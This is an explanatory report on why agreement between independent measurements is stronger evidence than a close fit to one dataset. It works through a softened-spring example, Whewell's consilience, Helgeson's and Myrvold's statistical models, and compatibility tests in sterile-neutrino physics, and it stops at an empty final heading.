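# When independent measurements provide stronger evidence than curve fitting to one dataset

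## What does it mean to measure the same quantity independently?

Scientists often measure one quantity in two unrelated ways and compare the results. Agreement between the results is a different kind of evidence from *goodness of fit*, which is how closely a model reproduces the data it was fitted to. A model can fit its data well and still give a wrong value, because an error shared by all the data doesn't worsen the fit. Philosophers have discussed agreement between independent measurements since the nineteenth century, and most of the terms needed to discuss it come from curve fitting.

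### One object, two measurements

*The Confirmational Significance of Agreeing Measurements* (Helgeson, 2013) describes an experimenter who hangs an object from a spring scale, notes the reading, takes the object off and repeats this several times. The *quantity* she wants to measure is the object's mass. Her readings differ slightly, so she needs a *model* of how they arise, which here is that they scatter around the true mass in a bell curve. The model's *parameter* is the centre of that curve, an adjustable number that stands for the mass. Her *estimate* is the parameter value that makes her readings most probable, which under this model is their average.

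Suppose five readings come out at 2.03, 1.98, 2.01, 1.97 and 2.01 kilograms, which average 2.00. A *residual* is a reading minus the fitted model's value, here 2.00, so the first residual is 0.03 and the second is −0.02. Statisticians judge the overall fit by squaring each residual, dividing the square by the expected variance (the typical squared error of one reading) and adding up the results. The total is called *chi-squared*, and small values mean a close fit. If this scale's readings typically stray by 0.02 kilograms, the variance is 0.0004 and chi-squared is 6.

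Whether a chi-squared of 6 is large depends on the *degrees of freedom*, the number of observations minus the number of parameters adjusted to fit them. Five readings and one parameter leave four degrees of freedom. (Taking the average forces the residuals to sum to zero, so only four of them can vary freely.) If the model is right, chi-squared should be within a few units of the number of degrees of freedom, so the fit is acceptable.

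Now the experimenter measures the same mass without weighing anything. She applies a known force to the object, tracks its motion and calculates the mass from Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration. Helgeson notes that astronauts find their "weight" in orbit this way. Her data are now positions and times, and her model is an equation of motion with some random observation error added. The two data sets are *disjoint*, meaning they share no observations. The models also look nothing alike, and each could contain parameters that the other lacks, but the mass appears in both, so she has two estimates of it.

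Suppose the spring has softened with age and is now 5 percent less stiff than its label. An object of 1.90 kilograms then stretches it far enough to read 2.00. The five readings are still the ones listed above, with the same residuals and chi-squared of 6. But under a force of one newton, starting from rest, the 1.90-kilogram object travels about 1.05 metres in two seconds, while a 2.00-kilogram object travels 1.00 metre. A ruler and a stopwatch can detect that difference.

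Two separate estimates of the same unknown quantity can disagree, whereas a single estimate has nothing to contradict it. Having more separate estimates than unknown quantities is called *overdetermination*, and each surplus estimate could reveal that the estimates are inconsistent.

A reader might object that five readings of one mass already outnumber the unknown. They do, and chi-squared makes use of the surplus. But those four degrees of freedom compare readings from one scale with each other, so they test the scatter and nothing else. Suppose the second experiment also yields five observations. If each data set gets its own value for the mass, the two fits have 4 + 4 = 8 degrees of freedom between them. If a single mass has to serve for both, there are ten observations and one parameter, which makes nine. The ninth degree of freedom is the comparison between the two estimates, and it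 adds this much to chi-squared:

(first estimate − second estimate)² ÷ (variance of the first + variance of the second)

The formula is exact when each model's predictions are linear in the shared parameter, and it is close enough here. The average of the five scale readings has a typical error of about 0.009 kilograms. If the second experiment gives 1.90 kilograms with a typical error of 0.01 kilograms, the disagreement of 0.10 kilograms adds about 56 to a total that should be near 9. No single mass fits both datasets, even though each model fits its own data well.

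### Unrelated errors, related estimates

The second experiment could expose the soft spring only because it did not use that spring. If the experimenter had produced her "known" force with the same spring and trusted its label, the real force would have been 5 percent weaker than she believed. The object would have accelerated less than expected, and she would have calculated 2.00 kilograms again. The two estimates would have agreed on the wrong number even though they came from separate data sets. An error that shifts two or more estimates together is a *shared error*. It can come from a shared instrument or from an assumption common to both models.

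Two estimates are *independent*, in the sense that matters for exposing such errors, if their errors are unrelated once the true value of the quantity is given. Write the first estimate as m + e₁ and the second as m + e₂, where m is the true mass. Independence is a condition on e₁ and e₂: someone who knew m, and knew how far the scale had missed it, would be no better placed to guess how far the other method had missed it. (How nearly real sources meet this condition, and what partial dependence costs, is a large subject of its own.)

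The two estimates should be correlated even when the measurements are independent, because both contain the true mass m. If an experimenter measures twenty objects of different mass by both methods, the objects that come out heavy on the scale should also come out heavy under the push. Provided that neither error depends on the mass, the covariance of the two estimates across the objects equals the variance of the true masses plus the covariance of the errors. Independence makes the covariance of the errors zero, so only the variance of the true masses remains. A lack of any correlation across a varied set of objects would suggest that at least one method isn't measuring mass.

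*Unification, Explanation, and the Composition of Causes in Newtonian Mechanics* (Forster 1988) describes a version with coins. Two different machines each toss every coin in a large and varied collection many times, giving two frequencies of heads for each coin. Nobody can be sure beforehand that the two frequencies measure the same property of a coin, or any property of it. If plotting one frequency against the other shows the coins clustered around the line where the two are equal, this correlation is evidence that each coin has a real propensity to land heads and that both machines register it. The correlation doesn't prove that the measurements are independent, though, because a shared error that varied from coin to coin would also increase it.

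Helgeson uses "independent" differently. He calls two measurements independent when at least one competing hypothesis denies that they estimate a single quantity. He argues from this that agreement can favour the theory that posits the quantity, as well as the measured value. From here on, this report uses the sense that concerns errors.

### Whewell's consilience

In *Novum Organon Renovatum* (1858), William Whewell distinguished two ways a hypothesis can succeed. It can predict new facts of the same kind as those that suggested it, or it can account for facts of a different kind that its inventor had not considered. Whewell thought the second was far stronger evidence and called it the "Consilience of Inductions", which is still the best-known name for the idea. By "induction" he meant binding a class of facts together under one general idea, and "consilience" means jumping together. He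 did not believe that a false hypothesis could make "rules springing from remote and unconnected quarters" arrive at one point.

Whewell's examples are mostly of laws that explained facts beyond those they were devised to explain. Newton inferred his gravitational force from disturbances in the motions of the moon and planets, and it also explained the slow precession of the equinoxes. Whewell contrasted this with Newton's theory of light, which held that particles of light pass through alternating "fits" of easy transmission and easy reflection. Newton had devised the fits to explain the colours of thin plates, such as the film of air between two pieces of glass pressed together. They explained those colours, but they could not explain the coloured fringes at the edges of shadows.

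The physician and physicist Thomas Young, for example, calculated the wavelength of light from the colours of thin plates and later from the fringes of shadows. Whewell wrote that the two results "agree very nearly", and his *History of the Inductive Sciences* also describes "a very close accordance".

Young's own figures agree less closely. In *Experiments and Calculations relative to physical Optics* (1804), he calculated the smallest path difference at which two portions of light cancel. The fringes gave 0.0000127 inch, and Newton's measurements of thin plates gave 0.0000112, about one-eighth less. That path difference is half a wavelength, so the figures correspond to wavelengths of roughly 645 and 569 nanometres. Young thought the match "fully sufficient" to assign both phenomena to one cause.

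The fringe figure, however, is the average of three experiments that Young chose because he judged them least affected by some unknown deviation of the light. Another set of observations, in which Newton had passed light between two knife edges, gave values around 0.0000167, about 50% larger than the thin-plate figure. Young reported all this openly and had a physical guess about the cause. But he also knew what number the fringes ought to give, because he had already derived wavelengths from Newton's thin plates in 1801. *The origins of the concept of interference* (Mollon, 2002) recounts this derivation, which included a value for yellow (576 nanometres in modern units) within a nanometre of typical modern estimates. Two of the three chosen fringe experiments were also Newton's, so much of the data on both sides came from the same observer. The agreement was still real evidence, but rather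 weaker than Whewell made it sound.

Whewell went further, writing that he knew of no case in the history of science where consilience had favoured a hypothesis that later proved false. Coko (2023), in *Hypothesis and Consilience in the Nineteenth Century*, points out that Whewell's two model cases, Newtonian gravitation and the wave theory of light, are not strictly true by present standards. John Stuart Mill had earlier objected on logical grounds that some other hypothesis might explain the same facts equally well, however varied they were. He also denied that it mattered whether the facts were expected or came as a surprise. Mill's objection seems right against Whewell's claim of certainty, but it does not count against the weaker claim that a false hypothesis is less likely than a true one to pass this sort of test.

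Commentators still disagree about what exactly "jumps together" in a consilience. Many have taken Whewell to mean that two laws, found separately, both follow from one hypothesis. Forster rejects this because the condition is too easy to satisfy. Kepler's three laws of planetary motion all follow from a hypothesis that simply joins them with "and", but nobody would count that as evidence for anything. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry's account, the different kinds of event turn out to share a cause. Forster thinks consilience is essentially numerical. Fitting a formula to one class of facts fixes the values of its coefficients (parameters, in the terms used above). Consilience occurs when coefficients fixed separately, from different classes of facts, agree or stand in some lawlike relation. He calls this the "over-determination" of the coefficients.

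On this reading, Newton's case looks much like the spring and the push. Each planet's orbit gives its own value for the strength of the sun's pull, after correcting for distance with the inverse-square law. Kepler's third law, that the cube of a planet's distance is in a fixed ratio to the square of its period, implies that all these values are the same. Newton explained the match by treating them all as measurements of the sun's mass. Forster treats mass on a spring and mass on a balance the same way. "Spring-mass" and "balance-mass" could have been two properties, and the reason to believe they are one is that their values agree.

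Forster concedes that his interpretation is not the standard one. Whewell's text supports it only in part, since the passage on Young's wavelength comes near the end of a list of mostly explanatory successes. Its advantage as an account of why such cases persuade is that it specifies what one would have to measure and what result would count against the theory.

It also sharpens Whewell's ranking of evidence. For the softened spring, taking five hundred readings instead of five would cut the typical error of the average from 0.009 kilograms to 0.0009, but the average would still settle near 2.00. A more flexible curve in place of the bell shape might follow the scatter of the readings more closely, but it could not reveal the missing 5 percent. In a later paper, *A Philosopher's Guide to Empirical Success* (2007), Forster separates fit that earns a theory credit from what he calls "fudged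 fit", and proposes that empirical success comes from the agreement of independent measurements. To support that proposal, we first need to explain what a second, separate estimate adds that more data of the first kind, or a closer fit, would not.

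## What can a good fit to the data hide?

A little algebra shows why the softened spring leaves no trace in the fit. Write each reading on the scale as

yᵢ = m + b + eᵢ

where m is the true mass, b is a constant *bias* (0.10 kilograms for this object on the softened spring) and eᵢ is random scatter that averages out to zero in the long run. The estimate is the average of the n readings, which equals m + b + ē, where ē is the average of the scatter. Each residual is therefore

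yᵢ − (m + b + ē) = eᵢ − ē

and b has dropped out. Chi-squared depends only on the residuals, so it comes out the same whether the bias is zero, 0.10 kilograms or a tonne. A cleverer statistic wouldn't help, because m and b affect the readings only through their sum. A 1.90-kilogram object on the soft spring and a 2.00-kilogram object on a sound one give any set of readings exactly the same probability.

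Taking more readings reduces ē and does nothing to b. If a single reading typically strays by σ, the expected squared error of the average is

b² + σ²/n

With σ = 0.02 kilograms, the typical total error is 0.1004 kilograms after five readings and 0.1000 after five hundred. The *standard error*, which is the typical error of an estimate as calculated from the scatter alone, shrinks tenfold, so the gap between the estimate and the true mass grows from about 11 standard errors to about 110. The extra readings barely reduce the total error, but they make the experimenter more confident in a wrong value. Robert Millikan's oil-drop value for the charge of the electron had this kind of bias because he used a slightly wrong figure for the viscosity of air.

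Now add a second instrument with its own bias b′ and its own scatter. Its average is m + b′ + ē′, and subtracting it from the first average gives

(b − b′) + (ē − ē′)

This time the true mass has dropped out, so the experimenter can make the comparison without knowing it. More readings also become useful again, because they shrink the noise term ē − ē′ until any gap between the biases stands out. There is no gap to detect if b and b′ are equal, which would be a coincidence for biases with unrelated causes but is certain if both methods rely on the same soft spring. The experimenter also can't tell from the difference which instrument is at fault. A gap of 0.10 could come from biases of 0.10 and 0, or 0 and −0.10, or 0.35 and 0.25.

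Residuals can reveal some systematic errors. If the spring had softened during the session, the later readings would have crept upwards and the residuals would show a trend. But residuals cannot reveal the part of an error that the model's parameters absorb, and each extra parameter allows the model to absorb more kinds of error. The weighing model has one parameter, a constant, so it can absorb a constant error. A straight-line model can also absorb an error that grows steadily along the line, which would change the fitted slope.

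### Fits that could hardly have failed

Extra parameters also make a close fit weaker evidence for a theory, even when the instruments are perfect. A theory that could have matched every plausible result gains no support from matching the actual one. In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, Roberts and Pashler (2000) criticised psychologists for treating close fits as support for theories with adjustable parameters. They argued that a reader also needs to know how flexible the theory is (what it could not have fitted), how variable the data are (how firmly they rule out results the theory could not fit) and whether other outcomes were likely.

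The number of parameters is only a rough guide to a model's flexibility. Bonifay, Cai and colleagues describe a model's "fitting propensity", its tendency to fit many possible patterns of data, and credit Preacher (2006) with showing that this depends on the form of the equation as well as the number of parameters. An extreme case is a sine wave of fixed height whose only adjustable number is its frequency. If the frequency has no upper limit, the wave can pass arbitrarily close to almost any finite set of points within its height. A straight line cannot do this, even though it has two parameters.

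Roberts and Pashler also claimed that no theory supported mainly by good fits seemed to have led to demonstrable progress. Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples, three of them from outside psychology, including Kepler. The *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* accepted those three as good science but denied that they were counterexamples, because in each case it was clear how the data might have contradicted the theory. This makes the historical claim hard to refute, since a successful theory with a good fit can usually be redescribed as one that risked failure. The underlying standard still seems right. In *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, Vanpaemel (2020) requires a theory to survive a test it might plausibly have failed.

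The fit to the five scale readings is a test of the scatter by that standard, since the scatter could have been far larger, but it is not a test of the spring.

### Overfitting and held-out data

A model that is too flexible fits the random errors in its data as well as the pattern. Statisticians call this *overfitting*, and it usually makes the model fit the old data closely but predict new data badly. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that overfitting gives scientists an empirical reason to prefer simpler models. They relied on a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike for estimating how well a fitted model would predict new data from the same source.

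The scale readings illustrate the theorem. An absurd rival to the one-parameter model has five parameters, one for the first weighing in a session, one for the second, and so on. It reproduces all five readings exactly, so its chi-squared is zero. If the readings scatter around a constant, the one-parameter model has an expected chi-squared of 4. The experimenter then takes five fresh readings and compares them with the old fitted values. The rival's predictions are just the old readings, so each new residual contains scatter from both the old and the new reading. Its expected chi-squared is therefore 10, compared with 6 for the one-parameter model.

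In general, a correct model with k parameters has an expected chi-squared of N − k on the N observations used to fit it, and N + k on N fresh ones. When the scatter is bell-shaped and its size is known, the *Akaike information criterion* adds this difference of 2k to the chi-squared from the original fit and selects the model with the lowest total. For the readings given earlier, the one-parameter model scores 6 + 2 = 8 and the five-parameter rival scores 0 + 10 = 10. An extra parameter improves the score only if it lowers chi-squared by more than 2.

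Holding out data is a more direct way to detect overfitting. The experimenter sets some readings aside, fits the model to the rest and checks its predictions against the held-out readings. A curve that follows all the noise in 400 readings will not predict the noise in another 100, so its residuals will be visibly larger for the held-out readings than for the original ones.

This check cannot detect a constant bias. Each held-out reading equals m + b plus new scatter, and the prediction for it is m + b + ē, so b cancels as before. The prediction errors are the same size as they would be with a sound spring. Adding a parameter for b to the model would not change chi-squared, because the readings depend only on the sum m + b, so Akaike's criterion gives the experimenter no reason to add one either.

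Myrvold and Harper (2002), in *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference*, stress that Akaike's criterion estimates only how well a model would fit a repetition of the same experiment. Repeating the experiment with the soft spring would repeat the error. They also show that a model can do well on repetitions and fail badly outside them. In their example, 100 points with x between −1 and 1 scatter around the bell-shaped curve 10e^(−x²), and the model is a sum of sines and cosines. Five terms tend to give a good fit, and more than five overfit. But the sines and cosines repeat every two units, so the fitted curve has the same height at x = 2 as at x = 0, near 10, while the true curve has fallen to about 0.18. Testing the model on held-out points from the original interval would not reveal this failure.

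In a second example, Myrvold and Harper use the six planets known to Newton to compare Kepler's third law with a polynomial that has five adjustable coefficients. The polynomial fits the six observed periods more closely, and would still do so if astronomers measured the same planets again, but it is less reliable for predicting periods at distances between those of the planets. They conclude that science needs a richer standard than this sort of predictive accuracy, and propose that a theory should let scientists measure the same causal quantity from different phenomena and get results that agree.

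### Disagreement inside a combined fit

When an analyst fits two sources together and looks only at the total chi-squared, a good fit can hide disagreement between them. *Testing the statistical compatibility of independent data sets* (Maltoni and Schwetz, 2003) describes a way to separate this disagreement from everything else in the total. The paper calls the method "parameter goodness-of-fit", though *compatibility test* is a plainer name.

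The analyst first fits each data set alone, letting it have its own best parameter values, and then fits all the sets together with one common set of values. The common values can't suit any one set better than its own best values do, so the combined chi-squared is at least as large as the sum of the separate ones:

smallest total chi-squared = sum of each set's own smallest chi-squared + remainder

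The remainder is how much chi-squared rises when the sets have to share parameter values. For two estimates of a single parameter, it is the same term that comparing the spring with the push added to chi-squared.

The degrees of freedom split in the same way. Let N be the total number of observations and P the number of parameters in the combined model. Each set may be sensitive to only some of the parameters, or only to certain combinations of them, so let P₁, P₂ and so on be the number of independent combinations that each set can fix. The remainder then has

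(P₁ + P₂ + …) − P

degrees of freedom, which counts the parameters that couple the sets together. If two sets each fix the same single parameter, the result is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Maltoni and Schwetz prove that, when the model is right, the remainder follows the usual chi-squared distribution with this many degrees of freedom. The result is exact for bell-shaped errors and linear predictions, and approximate for large samples otherwise.

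In an invented example, two sets of 50 observations measure the same parameter, and each set alone has a chi-squared of 40 on 49 degrees of freedom. Their estimates differ by 4 standard errors of the difference, so fitting both sets with a single value adds 4² = 16 to the chi-squared. The combined chi-squared is 40 + 40 + 16 = 96 on 99 degrees of freedom. The *p-value*, which is the probability of a chi-squared at least this large if the model is right, is about 0.57, so the combined fit looks ordinary. Testing the added 16 separately, on one degree of freedom, gives a p-value of about 0.00006.

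The separate fits in this example are slightly better than expected, which helps hide the conflict, but it would be easy to miss even without that. If each set had a chi-squared of exactly 49, the total would be 114 on 99 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.14, which wouldn't worry most analysts. The conflict is hidden mainly because there are so many observations. A total with 99 degrees of freedom varies by about 14 through chance alone, so an extra 16 doesn't stand out. With 5 observations per set, the same conflict would give an overall p-value of about 0.004, and with 500 it would give about 0.36. The compatibility test gives a p-value of 0.00006 in all three cases.

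*Tests of goodness of fit to multiple data sets* (Collins and Pumplin, 2001) describes a paradox in how physicists use chi-squared. They accept a model even if its total chi-squared differs from the expected value by about √(2N), where N is the number of observations. Yet when they estimate a parameter from the same data, they treat a rise of just one unit above the minimum as a full standard error. With 100 observations, a parameter value nearly four standard errors from the best one can therefore still give an acceptable fit. The thresholds differ because repeating the experiment shifts the whole chi-squared curve up or down a lot but changes the parameter value at its minimum only a little.

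Their own invented case shows that a combined fit can also give a misleading estimate. Two experiments with 100 points each give 1.00 ± 0.18 and 0.00 ± 0.18 for the same parameter, a conflict of 3.9 standard errors. The combined fit gives 0.50 ± 0.13 with a chi-squared of 185 for 200 points. The fit is good and its quoted uncertainty is smaller than either experiment's, but neither experiment supports its central value.

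Collins and Pumplin blamed most conflicts of this size on what they called "bugs", unforeseen errors not covered by the stated uncertainties, such as a software fault, a mismeasured target or a mistake in the theory. They cited a study by Bukhvostov in which 65 of 933 data points from particle physics, or 7%, were off by more than three standard deviations, compared with the 0.3% expected from a normal distribution.

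### The neutrino case

Maltoni and Schwetz applied their test to real measurements of neutrinos, particles that come in three known types and change type as they travel. Some physicists had proposed a fourth, "sterile" type. In one version of the proposal, sterile neutrinos had to appear among neutrinos from the sun, among those that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere, or both, and a parameter called ηₛ set how much they contributed to each.

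The solar and atmospheric data each fitted the model well separately, with p-values of 84% and 99% (a high p-value means a close fit). Together they had a chi-squared of 126.7 on 140 degrees of freedom, a p-value of 78.3%. But the solar data fitted best with ηₛ near zero and the atmospheric data with ηₛ near one. The model required a sterile neutrino to take part in solar or atmospheric oscillations, and neither data set allowed much of a sterile contribution. The combined chi-squared was 21.5 higher than the sum of the two separate minimums. If the model were correct, a difference at least this large, on one degree of freedom, would have a probability of 3.54 in a million.

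Maltoni and Schwetz then added measurements from two experiments that detect neutrinos from nuclear reactors, KamLAND with 13 data points and CHOOZ with 14.

| Data combined | Overall fit | Coupling parameters | Compatibility test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar + atmospheric | 78.3% | 1 | 3.54 in a million |
| Solar + reactor | 98.0% | 2 | 93.5% |
| Solar + atmospheric + KamLAND | 88.1% | 3 | 75.3 in a million |
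| Solar + atmospheric + both reactor experiments | 95.0% | 3 | 75.3 in a million |

The reactor data have no bearing on ηₛ, so they could not resolve the conflict, but they improved the overall fit. CHOOZ is the clearest example. Its 14 data points carry almost no information about the parameters in the relevant range, but they raised the fit from 88.1% to 95.0% because the model agreed with them. They left the compatibility test unchanged.

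Adding KamLAND did raise the compatibility test's probability, from 3.54 to 75.3 in a million, because KamLAND agrees with the solar data on two other parameters. The remainder hardly grew, from 21.5 to 21.7, but the test now spread it over three degrees of freedom instead of one. So agreement on several parameters can dilute a conflict over one of them in this test too, although here the conflict was far too large for that to matter.

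Maltoni and Schwetz also thought the 99% fits were suspiciously good, and suggested that the experimenters had been very conservative in estimating their errors. Oversized error bars make every residual look small and leave more room in the total for a conflict to go unnoticed, so a fit that is much better than expected is a reason to check more closely.

Neutrino physicists have continued to use the test, mainly on a later model in which the fourth neutrino's mass is well separated from the other three. They usually compare experiments that look for neutrinos of another type appearing in a beam with experiments that look for the original type disappearing. *Updated global analysis of neutrino oscillations* (2018) reports an overall fit of around 65% despite a clear conflict between the two kinds of experiment, and gives the same explanation, that many data points have little sensitivity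 to sterile neutrinos.

The model can look even better by another common measure. *Light, Unstable Sterile Neutrinos* (2021) cites a global fit in which adding a sterile neutrino improved on the standard picture by five standard deviations, normally enough for physicists to claim a discovery. It also cites a test that found the appearance and disappearance data poorly compatible, with a p-value of 4 in a million. A large improvement in fit shows that something is wrong with the simpler model or with the data, but not that the new parameters describe a real particle. *Where Are We With Light Sterile Neutrinos?* (2019) considers the possibility that no sterile neutrino exists and that all the data sets have biases that happen to look like one. According to *Wilks's Theorem, Global Fits, and Neutrino Oscillations* (2022), the persistently low compatibility values have caused controversy within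 neutrino physics.

### Why the grouping matters

The compatibility test can also miss problems. Because it subtracts each set's smallest chi-squared, it ignores how well the model fits any single set. Two sets that the model fits very badly can still pass if they give the same parameter values. The test also requires the sets to have a parameter in common. The reactor and atmospheric data do not share one in this analysis, so their combined fit of 99.9% doesn't measure whether they agree. The standard calculation also assumes that the errors in different sets are unrelated, although an analyst who suspects a correlated error can add it to the model as an extra parameter.

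There is also no sharp mathematical line between testing compatibility and testing ordinary fit. Maltoni and Schwetz point out that the two tests become identical if the analyst treats every observation as its own data set. A model with an adjustable parameter can match a single observation perfectly, so each "set" has a chi-squared of zero, and subtracting these from the total leaves it unchanged. The five readings on the scale would then count as five estimates of the mass that agree with each other, with the same chi-squared of 6 on four degrees of freedom. But all five depend on one spring, and an error in that spring could shift them all without making them disagree.

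A bad grouping can also hide a conflict that a good one would expose. In the invented example with two sets of 50 observations, suppose an analyst shuffles them into two new groups, each with 25 observations from each source. If the two halves of each set are alike, fitting either group gives the same compromise value. Each group has a chi-squared of 20 + 20 + 8 = 48 on 49 degrees of freedom, where the 8 is its share of the original conflict. The total is still 96, so the remainder is zero. Every fit looks excellent, and the compatibility test does not detect the conflict.

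Passing a consistency test under an arbitrary division of the data means little, because inconsistent data can pass under many divisions. *Where Are We With Light Sterile Neutrinos?* correctly notes that even an arbitrary division of consistent data into halves should give overlapping solutions, and *Updated global analysis of neutrino oscillations* makes a similar point about any division into statistically independent sets. A failure under a division chosen in advance therefore counts against the model or the data. But an analyst who tries dozens of divisions and reports the worst will sometimes find a conflict that is due only to chance.

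Collins and Pumplin recommend choosing the groups in advance, so that a typical bug would affect the observations in each group together. A group might be one experiment, several experiments with similar techniques, or all the results that rely on a particular piece of theory. For the mass, the scale readings belong in one group because a soft spring would shift all of them, and the push belongs in another because the spring wouldn't affect it. Someone who had the ten numbers but no record of which instrument produced each couldn't group them this way.

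## Why can agreement support a theory as well as a number?

When the spring and the push give the same mass, an experimenter can conclude that the object's mass is close to the agreed value, and that both procedures measure a single property of the object, as Newton's physics implies. Helgeson argues that the first conclusion presupposes the second. If the procedures measured different properties, the experimenter would have no reason to treat the results as estimates of one number, let alone average them.

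Helgeson also thinks the conclusion about the property explains why agreeing measurements have mattered so much in the history of science. Thomas Young's main conclusion was that light is a wave, not that the wave has a particular length. Jean Perrin's main conclusion from the agreeing values of Avogadro's number was that atoms exist. Helgeson takes this history from other philosophers' case studies. His own contribution is a statistical model of how agreement can favour the theory.

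### One mean or two

In the model, an experimenter weighs one object 20 times on each of two spring scales. The readings on each scale have a variance of 1 (in grams squared, say). An average of 20 readings then has a variance of 1/20, or 0.05, and the difference between the two averages has a variance of 0.1.

Helgeson compares a one-mean hypothesis, on which all 40 readings scatter around the same value, with a two-mean hypothesis, on which each scale has its own mean and the two means are unconnected. The one-mean hypothesis represents a theory on which both scales measure mass, and the two-mean hypothesis represents any view on which they might not.

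He treats the difference between the two averages as the observation and asks which hypothesis made it more probable. The probability that a hypothesis gives to the data is its *likelihood*, and the *law of likelihood* holds that data favour whichever hypothesis has the higher one. (For a continuous quantity like this difference, the likelihood is the height of the probability curve at the observed value.)

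The one-mean hypothesis does not specify the mean, but the mean cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. The difference should therefore follow a bell curve centred on zero with a variance of 0.1. The two-mean hypothesis gives no probabilities for the difference without a *prior*, a probability distribution for the unknown means. Helgeson gives each mean a separate bell-shaped prior, centred on the same value, with a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5 grams). The difference then has a variance of 25 + 25 + 0.1 = 50.1.

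A bell curve's peak is lower the wider it is, so if the two averages agree exactly, the likelihood ratio is

√(50.1 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 22

in favour of one mean. For a difference of d grams, this has to be multiplied by

exp[−(d²/2) × (1/0.1 − 1/50.1)]

and the ratio falls to 1 when d is about 0.79. A smaller difference favours one mean, and a larger one favours two.

The break-even point of 0.79 grams is 2.5 standard errors of the difference. A difference of 0.62 grams would be at the threshold of the usual 5% test of compatibility, but it would still favour a single shared mean over two unrelated ones by about 3.3 to 1, because two unrelated means would usually be much further apart.

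Goodness of fit could never give this result, because two adjustable means always fit the 40 readings at least as closely as one does. When the averages agree exactly, the two hypotheses have the same chi-squared. Akaike's criterion adds a 2-point penalty for the extra parameter, so the one-mean hypothesis can gain at most 2 points from it, however many readings the experimenter takes. The likelihood ratio does depend on the number of readings. If each scale gave 2,000 readings and the averages still agreed exactly, the ratio would be about 224.

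If the single mean has the same prior as each of the separate means, one scale's average alone can't distinguish the hypotheses. Both hypotheses give the first scale's average the same bell curve, with a variance of 25.05, so the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever the scale reads. The same is true of the other scale, so all the evidence comes from how the two averages relate.

With a prior on the single mean, we can also use the value at which the averages agree, which their difference leaves out. If they agree exactly at the centre of the prior, they favour one mean over two unrelated means by about 16 to 1. If they agree 10 grams from the centre, the ratio is about 116 to 1, because two unrelated means would rarely both have the same unlikely value.

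### What the rival hypothesis has to assume

Helgeson's ratio of 22 depends on the prior variance of 25. Other choices give different answers:

| Prior variance of each separate mean | Likelihood ratio at exact agreement | Break-even difference (grams) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 224 | 1.04 |
| 25 | 22 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.33 |

As the two priors narrow around the same value, the ratio at exact agreement falls towards 1. Helgeson doesn't see this as a problem, because someone who is almost certain that the two means are equal no longer holds a distinct hypothesis. If the priors narrow around different values, agreement is even stronger evidence against the two-mean hypothesis.

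The top row is more of a problem. Helgeson writes that the comparison is, qualitatively, not very sensitive to the choice of priors. That is fair for the direction of the evidence, but its strength does depend on the priors, since making the rival vaguer can push the ratio arbitrarily high. In a real case, somebody has to justify a claim about how far apart two unrelated results could plausibly have been.

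Real rivals to a one-mean hypothesis range from complete theories to vague doubts. Ptolemy's astronomy is a complete theory in which the earth is at the centre and each planet has a small circle, or epicycle, with its own period. In Copernicus's system, those periods are repeated estimates of one quantity, the time the earth takes to go round the sun. A vague doubt might be that a result comes from dust on a microscope lens or a software glitch, which wouldn't be expected to affect a different instrument.

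That last condition matters because two scales with equally softened springs would also agree, but on the wrong weight. Agreement makes it more likely that the two numbers have a common source than separate ones, but it doesn't show that the common source is the quantity in the theory.

A theory may also connect some methods and not others. In his dissertation, *Diverse evidence, independent evidence, and Darwin's arguments from anatomy and biogeography* (2013), Helgeson extends the model to four methods of collecting data on a probability of heads. His hypotheses range from one probability for all four methods to a separate one for each. Agreement between two methods favours every hypothesis on which those two share a probability, so distinguishing a fully unified theory from a partly unified one requires further methods.

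### Phenomena that carry information about each other

Helgeson describes the feature of his model that produces the ratio as a special case of an earlier and more general idea. Myrvold (2003), in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, proposed that a theory unifies two phenomena when it makes one of them informative about the other. He measures this with *mutual information*. For two pieces of evidence e₁ and e₂, given a hypothesis h, it is

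I(e₁, e₂ | h) = log₂ [P(e₁ and e₂ | h) ÷ (P(e₁ | h) × P(e₂ | h))]

Given h, the mutual information between e₁ and e₂ is zero if learning e₁ leaves the probability of e₂ unchanged, and one bit if learning e₁ doubles that probability. The degree to which h unifies the evidence, U, is this quantity minus the mutual information between e₁ and e₂ without assuming h.

Suppose we measure the support that evidence gives a hypothesis by the factor by which it multiplies the hypothesis's probability, again as a base-2 logarithm. Bayes' theorem then implies that

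support from both = support from e₁ + support from e₂ + U

So a unifying theory can gain more support from two facts together than from the same facts taken one at a time. This doesn't require assuming that nature is simple or adding a bonus for elegance. In the example of the two scales, neither average alone favours either hypothesis, so the whole 16-to-1 ratio at the centre of the prior comes from the difference in U, about 4 bits.

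Myrvold's main example is Mars, which takes 1.88 years to travel round the zodiac and appears to stop and move backwards for a while every 2.14 years. On the Copernican system, this happens when the earth overtakes Mars. The earth completes one orbit a year and Mars completes 1/1.88 of an orbit, so the interval between overtakings must be 1 ÷ (1 − 1/1.88), or 2.14 years. On a version of the Ptolemaic system that states no link between the epicycle and the sun, the two periods are separate and an astronomer has to measure both.

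Imagine an astronomer who doesn't yet know the interval and gives the correct value, 2.14 years, a probability of 1 in 100. Once she learns that Mars takes 1.88 years to go round, the Copernican system makes 2.14 certain, while the bare Ptolemaic system leaves it at 1 in 100. Together, the two numbers favour Copernicus by 100 to 1, or 6.6 bits, even if neither number alone favours either system. Other planets add to the total in the same way.

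Newton's argument for gravitation has a similar structure. If the sun's pull on all the planets varies as a single power of distance, we can calculate the exponent from how fast one planet's elliptical orbit rotates. An orbit that doesn't rotate gives −2, and one that rotates 3 degrees per revolution would give about −2.016. The exponent also determines how the periods of different planets compare, so one planet's orbit provides evidence about Kepler's third law. It would not provide that evidence if a separate, unrelated force acted on each planet.

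Only theories with open parameters get this gain. Once every parameter is set, both systems make all the observations certain, so one observation can't carry information about another. For the same reason, a hypothesis that just joins two facts with "and" does not unify them. This answers Forster's worry about joining Kepler's three laws.

Myrvold distinguishes this advantage from the resistance to overfitting that Forster and Sober found in simpler models. Overfitting matters less as measurements become more precise, but a unifying theory keeps its advantage.

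### Coincidences written into a theory

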